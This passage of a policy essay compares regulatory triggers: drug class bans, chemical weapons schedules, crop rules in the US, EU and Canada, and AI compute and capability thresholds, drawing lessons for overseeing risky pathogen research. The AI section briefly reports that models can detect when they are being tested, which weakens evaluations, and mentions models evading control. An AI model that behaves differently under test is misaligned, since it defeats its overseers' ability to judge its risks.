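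Class definitions also have gaps. In 2022 the British council proposed one for nitazenes, but by late 2023 it had noted that a newly detected nitazene fell outside it (ACMD, 2023). The council kept recommending further nitazenes by name and widening the definition. When it drafted a definition for orphines, it observed that Germany's left out a group that included a drug already on sale online. A broader definition could also cover useful medicines, because some close relatives of orphines are used to treat psychosis.

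A 2019 American bill, which Congress didn't pass, would have put into Schedule I a class of opioids defined by how they act in the body, regardless of their structure. This would have covered nitazenes and orphines before most of them reached the market. But the class also includes morphine, which hospitals depend on, so the bill would have needed exceptions for medicines.

### The British test of effect

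Britain adopted a test of effect in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which makes it an offence to produce or supply any substance that people are likely to use for its effect on the mind, however harmless, unless the law exempts it. The Act exempts tobacco, caffeine, medicines and drugs already listed under the older Misuse of Drugs Act, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. The 2016 Act's main target was shops that openly sold "legal highs", many of which were new drugs designed to stay off the list.

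After the UK passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, shops largely stopped selling "legal highs". The Home Office's 2018 *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* also found that use among adults had fallen considerably, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took these drugs, according to UNODC's summary. But chemists went on developing new substances, some users may have moved to other harmful drugs, and use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among prisoners and homeless people. Street dealers charged more for stronger products, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures*. The law removed the advantage of selling an unlisted drug in a shop, but street dealers who were already breaking the law had less reason to heed it.

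The test of effect produced its own disputes, and even the government's experts had trouble deciding what "psychoactive" covered. In 2016 the advisory council and ministers agreed that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that give a brief rush, were outside the Act because they act on the brain only indirectly. Two years later, in a case about laughing gas, the Court of Appeal found no distinction in the law between direct and indirect effects.

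Britain also kept listing drugs. The orphines came under the 2016 Act as soon as they arrived, because they are plainly psychoactive. The advisory council still asked ministers in April 2026 to list seven of them by name and add two class definitions, mainly so that courts could impose heavier penalties. Supplying a psychoactive substance carries up to seven years in prison. Supplying any of the seven orphines carries up to 14 years under a temporary order that took effect on June 11, 2026, according to the UK government's *Circular 002/2026* (2026). The policing minister told MPs that orphines had by then contributed to at least 22 deaths in the UK, as recorded in Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026).

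The temporary order covers only seven named drugs, because the evidence of immediate danger was strongest for them. The minister wrote in the UK government's *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines* (2026) that permanent control needs votes in both Houses of Parliament, which can take months. Listing a drug can also create an unexpected gap. Possessing a psychoactive substance in prison is an offence under the 2016 Act, but that Act doesn't apply to drugs listed under the older one, and the temporary order has no possession offence. ACMD warned that prisoners could therefore possess the seven orphines without committing that offence, just when the government was trying to tighten control of these drugs.

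Governments elsewhere also still list individual drugs by name. The DEA issued a rule on seven fentanyl relatives in September 2025, two months after Congress permanently banned the whole class (Federal Register, 2025). UN members added two more nitazenes to the international lists in 2026 (UNODC, *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force*, 2026). Listing a drug by name quickly establishes what it is and which penalties apply, even when a broader test already makes it illegal.

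### Burdens on medical research

Class-wide control covers some harmless substances because drugs with similar structures can have very different effects. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally close to heroin. The DEA once listed a relative of fentanyl because of its structure, then removed it a year later when tests found no potential for abuse. Civil rights groups told GAO of at least three prosecutions after 2018 involving that substance, though Justice Department officials thought such a prosecution unlikely. A dealer with 100 grams of a mixture containing any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue faces at least ten years in prison.

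The health department couldn't say how many harmless or useful substances the class contains. Its officials doubted that they could ever finish the usual evaluation, because the class was large and included drugs that didn't yet exist. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that Congress was bypassing the scientific and medical review that normally comes before a permanent listing. Supporters of the ban could answer that the DEA had fallen behind because it had to wait for evidence on each drug.

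Researchers who want to study a Schedule I drug need permission from their institution, their state and the DEA. The DEA approved all 28 applications to study fentanyl relatives between February 2018 and January 2020, with a median wait of 56 days once the paperwork was complete. But the slowest took 216 days, and health officials said all the approvals together could take more than a year. One scientist at a small institution told GAO he had no registration because nobody there could help him with the process. Research organisations said students and junior scientists chose other drugs to avoid the trouble. The approval rate leaves out people who never applied, and research oversight has the same problem.

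Congress responded in the HALT Fentanyl Act with changes that address delay. A scientist who already has a registration and federal funding can now start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA. For someone without a registration, the DEA has 45 days to grant one or give reasons for refusing. Scientists who already hold a Schedule I registration can also keep working on a drug newly added to the schedule while they apply for permission. Anyone writing rules for risky biology could copy these changes.

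In 2019, a group of federal agencies recommended a faster way to remove drugs that turn out to be harmless, but Congress left it out. People who petition to move a drug to a different schedule can wait about nine years for an answer, according to plaintiffs in a lawsuit over marijuana. Fast removal matters more for a broad proxy than for a short list, because a broad proxy covers more things by mistake.

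### Banning chemical weapons by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now binds nearly every country. Under its general purpose criterion, the treaty bans any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and amount suit that purpose. The treaty defines a toxic chemical by the harm it can do to people or animals, regardless of how it is made, so a government can't avoid the ban by inventing a new poison.

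The criterion also covers ordinary chemicals that can be used as weapons. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and listing it would have put every waterworks under suspicion because it is used to purify drinking water. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces dropped chlorine on the towns of Saraqib and Douma in 2018. Using it this way broke the treaty even though it was unlisted.

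But inspectors can't observe a factory owner's purpose, so the treaty also has three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families. These determine much of what governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit. A country may hold no more than a tonne in total of the chemicals in Schedule 1, which have few uses except as weapons. The rules are lighter for Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors can also visit some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The drafters stated in the annex that the schedules aren't a definition of chemical weapons.

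A purpose test can be vague too. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether the exemption covered such drugs. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021, when they voted that spraying people with drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

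### The scheduling of the Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, helped to reveal it in the early 1990s, but the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't include the agents. Governments were reluctant to discuss them openly, partly for fear of spreading the knowledge.

In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after exposure to the same agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Governments could call the attack a violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention without first amending it, because its general ban had covered such weapons since 1997.

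A laboratory making a small amount of an unlisted agent to test protective equipment didn't have the same duties to declare its work and accept routine inspections as one using a Schedule 1 chemical. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add the Novichok families and some other nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since negotiators wrote them. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

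In August 2020, less than three months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW tests identified a nerve agent that resembled the newly scheduled ones but wasn't on the schedules. It was the first agent known to have been used after the update, and the general ban still applied to it.

The general ban lets governments condemn an attack with any poison, and the schedules give inspectors something to check before an attack happens. Research oversight also has to work before any harm occurs, and a test of purpose is much less useful there because nearly everyone who proposes a risky experiment has a legitimate purpose, as the mousepox and bird flu teams did. Rules for research therefore have to account for what the work might produce even when nobody means any harm, which is harder to judge than whether a poisoning violated the chemical weapons treaty.

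## Crops regulated by how they were made or by what they are

Regulators disagree over whether rules on new crops should depend on how breeders made a plant ("process-based" rules) or on the plant itself ("product-based" rules). Purpose plays almost no part in these rules, because hardly anyone breeds a crop to hurt people. Crops make the two approaches unusually easy to compare, because breeders can often produce the same trait by several methods. To get a crop that survives a weedkiller, they can expose seeds to radiation or chemicals until a useful mutation appears, edit a gene the plant already has, or insert a gene from another species. The United States, the European Union and Canada each chose a different trigger for regulation.

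### Two lawn grasses

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has regulated engineered crops since 1987 under laws against plant pests, such as harmful insects, fungi and bacteria. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the rule applies if someone used genetic engineering and a plant pest supplied the new DNA, received it or carried it into the cell. Officials can also regulate an engineered organism if they have reason to believe it is itself a pest. Anyone who wants to plant a covered organism outdoors or move it between states must get a permit or notify the department, unless the developer has already persuaded officials that it poses no plant-pest risk.

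For years this covered nearly every engineered crop, but only because of the methods laboratories used. Voosen explained in *In major shift, USDA clears way for GM bluegrass* (2011) that companies usually relied on genes or tools taken from microbes that the department treated as plant pests.

The lawn-care company Scotts developed two grasses that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The rule covered one of them, a creeping bentgrass developed with Monsanto. The companies ran field trials and laboratory tests and petitioned for its release, and USDA deregulated it in January 2017 (Genetic Literacy Project, *USDA will not regulate Scotts’ and Monsanto’s glyphosate-resistant GMO grass*, 2017). The other, a Kentucky bluegrass, contained new DNA from corn, rice and a small laboratory plant called Arabidopsis. Scotts inserted the DNA with a gene gun, so no plant pest was involved. When Scotts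 asked whether the rule applied, the department's plant health agency replied in July 2011 that it did not (APHIS, *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass*, 2011).

People worry about a grass like this because it might become a weed that is hard to kill, and leaving out plant-pest DNA does nothing to prevent that. The two grasses are different species, so one may well be riskier, but the trigger for regulation didn't depend on that difference. Whatever Scotts's reasons for using the gene gun, it seems to have given up little by avoiding plant pests, since the bluegrass still had the trait it wanted. Scotts soon told the department that it was about to start field trials of a second bluegrass made the same way.

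USDA did consider whether the first bluegrass might become a serious weed. It has a separate power to control noxious weeds, however they were made, and two campaign groups had asked it to use that power. APHIS's *Noxious Weeds Program Proposed Rules* records that the department carried out a weed risk assessment and decided the likely harm was too small to justify doing so. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained in The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass* that a plant with no potential to become a plant pest "can escape regulation entirely". In *A Hole in the Regulation of GMOs that Kudzu Could Fit Through*, her organisation later objected that Scotts employees were going to plant the grass at home.

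### The 2020 revision

USDA revised its rule on genetically engineered organisms in May 2020, after nearly 15 years of proposals, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). The new rule was meant to regulate organisms by their properties rather than by how they were made, and it exempted many plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. Officials had exempted at least 99 plants by the end of 2024, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024). But the rule still applied only to engineered organisms, so it did not cover a conventionally bred plant with the same trait as an engineered one.

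Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 a federal judge, James Donato, struck down the whole rule. He found that USDA had argued for over a decade that its rule should also address noxious weeds, then left them out without explaining why. He didn't object to regulating plants by their properties, but he did criticise the exemption for plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. In a passage quoted in Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants*, he accused the department of ignoring evidence that the exemption's premise was "without scientific basis".

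The ruling restored the old trigger, but only for new plants. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* confirms that exemptions granted before the ruling remain valid. Two similar plants may therefore now be treated differently because one developer applied earlier.

The old trigger was still in use in November 2026, when USDA announced a petition for nonregulated status for corn, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026). Under that trigger, a developer who inserts the same gene into the same crop a second time has to petition again. USDA wants to end such repeat reviews. In June it sent the White House an interim rule that would, among other things, exempt products it had already cleared, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). In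 May it had asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered from conventional organisms at all.

### Gene editing in Europe

The EU's Directive 2001/18 defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) mainly by technique, as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that doesn't happen naturally through mating or recombination. Organisms mutated with radiation or chemicals fit that description, but the directive exempts them because breeders had used those methods for decades with few problems.

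Gene editing, which arrived later, can make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's DNA, and people disagreed about whether the exemption for mutagenesis (causing mutations on purpose) covered it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. A plant with a given mutation could therefore be exempt if a breeder had used radiation, but need full GMO authorisation if the breeder had used gene editing.

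This distinction is hard to enforce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that if two plants have identical DNA, no laboratory test can establish that one came from editing and the other from ordinary breeding. The usual argument for naming techniques, that they are easy to check, holds in a laboratory, where a committee can read the researcher's plan. It does not hold for imported grain, because the inspector has no such plan.

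*Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada* (Smyth, Gleim and Lubieniechi, 2020) reports that BASF and Bayer said within days of the ruling that they would stop investing in gene editing in the EU. BASF had already moved its crop biotechnology research out of Europe in 2012, after waiting 13 years for approval of a potato, so the ruling wasn't its first reason to leave. The paper also cites experts' estimate that a gene-edited crop takes 5 years and $10.5 million to develop and approve if officials treat it as conventional, and 14 years and $24.5 million if they treat it as a GMO.

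### The EU law of 2026

The EU adopted the replacement, Regulation 2026/1388, on June 17, 2026. It took effect on July 16, but most of it applies only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. The old rules remain in force until then, almost ten years after the 2018 ruling.

The EU's new law still regulates plants partly by how they were made. It covers a plant only if someone made it by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis, which means inserting DNA from plants that breeders could have crossed with it. Plants containing DNA from species that can't be crossed with them stay under the GMO rules. EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*, which announced the vote, is therefore only partly right to describe a shift towards regulating plants by "what they finally look like genetically and not how they were made".

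Officials then sort the plants by the genetic result. To qualify for category 1, which exempts a plant from the GMO rules, an edited plant has to meet limits such as these:

- each substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), though a deletion can be any length;
- there are no more than three changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein;
- there are no more than 20 changes for each set of chromosomes.

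Plants made by cisgenesis must meet separate conditions on what DNA is inserted and whether it interrupts an existing gene. Everything else goes into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment and authorisation.

These limits are clear, and a laboratory can check them. But they measure how much of the DNA changed, and a very small edit can affect a plant greatly while a long deletion may have no noticeable effect. The drafters reason that changes of this kind also arise in nature and in ordinary breeding, so the plants should be about as safe as ordinary ones. They describe the check as a technical step with no risk assessment. The genetic result is therefore another proxy for risk, though probably a better one than the method.

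The law also has a third trigger, based on traits. A plant can't enter category 1 if its developers intended it to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide. The stated reason for excluding weedkiller-tolerant plants is that careless use of them can breed resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". But the exclusion applies only to plants made by the new techniques. A weedkiller-tolerant crop produced with radiation could lead to the same resistant weeds, and farmers could grow it without GMO authorisation.

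### Canada's novel traits

Canada has decided which plants to regulate by their traits since 1996. Its seed regulations cover "plants with novel traits", meaning those with a trait that is new to the Canadian environment and could affect safety, however breeders produced it. Officials consider whether the plant might become a weed, pass genes to wild relatives, make plant pests worse, harm other species or reduce biodiversity. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) says it has assessed more than 90 weedkiller-tolerant plants, including over 25 produced by conventional methods.

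The table compares the triggers for a crop with a newly developed tolerance to a weedkiller, assuming nobody suspects the crop itself of being a plant pest.

| How breeders produced the trait | United States, 2026 | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation or chemicals | Not covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, shorter assessment |
| Small edit to the plant's own gene | Depends on any use of plant-pest material | Covered as a GMO | Covered in category 2, because of the trait | Covered, shorter assessment |
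| Gene from an unrelated plant, by gene gun | Not covered | Covered as a GMO | Covered as a GMO | Covered |
| Gene from a plant pest | Covered | Covered as a GMO | Covered as a GMO | Covered |

Only Canada covers all four, which is the main attraction of a trait test. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as novel, and under the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Directive 94-08* the developer decides. In 2018 Smyth and colleagues surveyed plant breeders about the system. Of the 93 respondents, 48 per cent found the guidance on novelty clear and 26 per cent found it unclear. Some 34 per cent had dropped a project or an idea because they judged that it would count as novel, 19 per cent had changed their breeding goals to avoid the rule, and 22 per cent had seen at least one proposal turned down because of uncertainty about novelty. Only 6 per cent had abandoned a product already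 on its way to market after learning that it was novel, so most of the effect comes before officials have seen anything.

These figures probably make the rule look worse than it is. CropLife Canada, a trade group for pesticide and seed companies, commissioned and partly funded the survey. The researchers invited 430 people but did not choose them at random, and breeders with a grievance had more reason to reply. Many respondents also skipped the questions about changed plans. About as many respondents agreed (27 per cent) as disagreed (26 per cent) that the novelty rule encourages investment and innovation.

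Breeders can also work around a trait test. According to AgroPages, Smyth described canola researchers who could have raised yields by 20 per cent at once with a gene-edited variety. Instead, they released the gain at 5 per cent a year over four years, so that no single variety would count as novel and fall under the rule.

In 2023 the Canadian agency tried to make novelty easier to judge. Under its new guidance, a plant always needs authorisation if it contains foreign DNA or has a new, commercially useful tolerance to a weedkiller. Otherwise breeders apply the general safety criteria themselves. Demands for guidance seem to have pushed a broad principle towards detailed rules, as with the British accounting standard. The condition about foreign DNA also brings back something close to a technique-based trigger, although Canada is the country best known for rejecting one.

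### Reasons to care about the method

A new technique might have side effects nobody has thought to look for, so its use can be a reasonable sign that the risks are uncertain. The EU's drafters used this argument to limit the new law to plants and to two techniques, on the grounds that people know less about the others. Edited animals and microbes still have no separate regulatory route in EU law (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

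The argument gets weaker as experience accumulates. The Canadian agency reviewed the research on unintended changes and concluded that gene editing generally causes fewer of them than conventional breeding. It also considered a report by the Canadian Biotechnology Action Network, a campaign group, which argued that the new techniques create new kinds of hazard. USDA says it has found no distinct set of plant-pest risks in decades of reviewing engineered plants and microbes, though it said so while looking for rules to remove. If unintended mutations were the main worry, the EU would have more reason to regulate the radiation-bred crops it exempts than gene-edited ones, because radiation causes random mutations. The better defence of the exemption is that people have eaten the exempted crops for a long time.

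Some people also care about the method for its own sake. The EU treats category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones but still bans them from organic farming. Sellers must label the seed, and a public database will record which technique the developers used. A shopper may want food made without gene editing for reasons other than safety, and no test of the finished plant can satisfy that preference. Oversight of dangerous research has no real equivalent, because people who fear an epidemic care little about how someone made the virus.

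### From crops to pathogens

Unlike reviewers of dangerous research, crop regulators can examine the product before deciding. The Canadian agency describes breeders who start with 8,000 to 12,000 plants, discard nearly all of them, and test the best few in different environments. By the time a breeder has to decide whether a trait is novel, people have usually watched the plant grow. A reviewer of pathogen research has to forecast the trait, and nobody can run a field trial to see how well a virus spreads among people. If Canadian breeders disagree about novelty even when they can examine the plant, disputes over forecasts are likely to be worse.

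The EU's test of equivalence would be dangerous if applied to pathogens. It is reassuring to know that a crop could have arisen naturally, because people have long grown and eaten such crops. Knowing this about a virus offers no such reassurance, since natural viruses have caused pandemics.

The right balance between misses and false alarms also differs between crops and pathogens. A missed weedkiller-tolerant grass can be a costly nuisance, but it spreads slowly compared with an epidemic, and people can usually fight it field by field. This justifies accepting more false alarms for pathogens than Canadian breeders would put up with. A breeder who drops a project to avoid review probably deprives the public of a useful crop, while a virologist who does so may deprive it of a vaccine or spare it a dangerous experiment. Counting abandoned virology projects wouldn't show which of these had happened.

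A technique becomes a weaker sign of uncertainty as it grows familiar, and this applies to both crops and dangerous research. USDA's trigger for regulation, like that of the NIH Guidelines, stayed in place after gene splicing was no longer new. An expiry date on a technique-based rule would at least force officials to decide whether the technique still deserved special treatment.

The canola case also shows a risk in outcome-based definitions. If reviewers compare each experiment only with the one before it, a laboratory could make a pathogen far more transmissible through a series of modest increases, none large enough to trigger review. The definition needs a fixed starting point, such as the laboratory's original strain, and reviewers have to measure the total change from it.

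## Computing power, capability tests and software export controls

Crop regulators can examine the plant itself, but lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence want to identify dangerous models before anyone builds them. Many have settled for counting the calculations used to train a model.

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of additions and multiplications that gradually adjust the model until it does well on examples. Training compute is the total number of these operations. People worry that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into computer systems unattended, so some rules use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, as well as compute thresholds. Compute is a proxy for capability, and a test result is a proxy for what people could do with the model outside the test.

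### The thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act uses both capability tests and computing power as proxies (*Article 51*, current wording on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website). A general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) falls into a stricter class, "systemic risk", if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations.

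The Commission can also put a model below that line in the stricter class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. A model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive, according to the AI Act Service Desk. The Commission's power to classify models this way works like a catch-all clause. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes it as a complement to the thresholds, which should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk.

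The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change Article 51. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and, among other changes, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The bigger change for makers of general-purpose models was enforcement. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

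The capability half of the definition is still loose, and the computing-power threshold is the only part a developer can apply by calculation alone. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models by that month and pointed companies to a code of practice.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must assess "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by outcome as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will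 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

SB 53 therefore resembles the 2012 US policy on pathogens, which covered research that could produce any of seven alarming effects, but only if it involved one of 15 agents. The law does not cover a model trained with less compute than its threshold, however dangerous the model is. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need another law.

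### Ways to stay below the line

A fixed computing-power threshold does not work well because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, which reduce the amount of training needed for a given ability.

Developers can also build on existing work. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

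Careful drafting closes some of these gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the EU's compute threshold, because a recital includes activities meant to enhance a model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. But even the EU wording doesn't mention the compute another company used to train a large model that a smaller one imitates.

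Extra work at the time of use is harder to count because it happens after training has finished. A user can let a model reason for longer, run it many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to tools and a memory. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does extra work during use. None of the main compute thresholds covers this extra work. Ansari says the European regime does not address it, which is true of the compute threshold but slightly overstated for the Act as a whole, since the Commission can consider tool use and autonomy when it designates a model.

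### How fast the required compute falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. They assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k log F + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is capability, F is training compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes built to the same recipe gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

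Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, which is California's threshold. If that requirement falls about sixfold a year, it will be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months, even if nobody tried to evade the rules.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. Estimates from different model families run from 1, which would mean no fall, to 50. Among other estimates, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the lead author of the benchmark study, later gave 10 as his best guess for all training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by tracking whichever model has reached a given capability with the least compute so far.

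| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI | About 60 times | 7 months |

For a law meant to catch every dangerous model, the most efficient developer matters more than the typical one, which is a reason to take the higher figures seriously. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which are the ones likely to fall below a computing threshold. However, developers may train models to do well on benchmarks without making them much better at anything else, which would exaggerate the progress. Some improvements also seem to help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design was 6.3 times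 as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern is general, small developers will catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

Epoch AI published a separate estimate in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure doesn't belong in this calculation because it measures cost in money, and the price of getting an answer from a model can fall without any change in the compute used to train that model.

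### One line with two jobs

The compute needed for a given ability is falling, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year. The largest have probably passed 10^26 operations. The EU's compute threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* warns that it may cover hundreds within a few years. Many of these will be far behind the most advanced models, which the systemic-risk rules were meant for.

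So over time, a fixed threshold covers more models that aren't leading ones and misses more that are dangerous. Officials who want to cover only the leading models should raise it, while those who want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability should lower it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues they will have to. No single threshold can do both, and disagreements about where to set it are often about which models it should cover.

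Both laws provide for revision. The Commission must amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with the technology, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. But *The Closing Window* points out that if efficiency keeps improving, someone might eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, which no compute threshold could usefully cover.

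Compute still has an advantage over capability tests, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts but can't test a model until it exists. A compute threshold does better on three criteria that California's reviewers must consider: whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

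*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses using compute as an "initial filter". Compute is easy to measure, so it can be used to select which models to test for dangerous capabilities. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her criticism is stronger against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger than against a first filter, provided that officials set the threshold low enough and keep adjusting it. But a filter still misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and distillation and extra computation during use will produce more of them.

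### Testing what a model can do

The large AI developers now publish frameworks listing which model abilities would worry them and how they would respond to each. For biology, they usually distinguish between helping beginners make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one. Anthropic calls its threshold for the second CB-2. OpenAI's April 2025 framework made much the same distinction, with the levels "high" and "critical".

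Developers test a model's capabilities by giving it questions written by specialists and tasks to carry out alone. They also have experts try to get dangerous help from it, and some run trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. The results go into a system card, a report published alongside the model. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports one such result, Anthropic's judgment that Claude Opus 4.8 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic had put safeguards on it anyway, because there was evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons.

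Anthropic also expected that Opus 4.8 without its safeguards would match or exceed Opus 4.7 in the relevant abilities, and it had judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6. Comparisons like these can hide a gradual rise, as with the Canadian canola. A fixed threshold such as CB-2 guards against this only if testers measure each new model against the threshold as well as against its predecessor.

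A capability threshold tracks what people fear much more closely than a compute threshold does, but the tests have serious weaknesses. Testers may miss an ability that a user might find after release with better instructions, better tools or a little fine-tuning. So although a high score proves that the model has the ability, a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try the right methods.

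Models can also detect when they are being tested. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs of this than in earlier models. A model that can detect a test won't necessarily do badly on it deliberately, but its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. Cultures in a dish don't pose this problem, and Volkswagen's cars did only because engineers programmed them to detect emissions tests.

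The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, all while it has a product waiting to be released. SB 53 leaves most of this arrangement in place. Large developers define their own capability thresholds, though they must publish them, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and avoid materially false statements about the risks. A company can therefore comply by setting a high threshold and honestly reporting that its model is below it. The Commission's new power to evaluate models itself is a more promising check, if it has enough qualified staff.

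### Grading biological training data

Counting operations works particularly badly for specialised biological models, which can be useful, and potentially dangerous, at a much smaller scale than a chatbot. The revoked US order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Another option is to control the data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade new data by the abilities it would probably add to a model trained on it.

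| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern, which is true of nearly all biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Worrying traits, such as a wider host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence and resistance to immunity or treatment in virus families likely to infect people |
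| 4 | How variants in families likely to cause human pandemics become worse than known natural viruses |

Level 0 data would stay open. Controls would tighten at higher levels, from user records to secure computing systems that researchers can work in but can't copy data out of. The 2026 US policy exempts purely computational research, so this proposal would add a check at a stage that the policy mostly does not cover.

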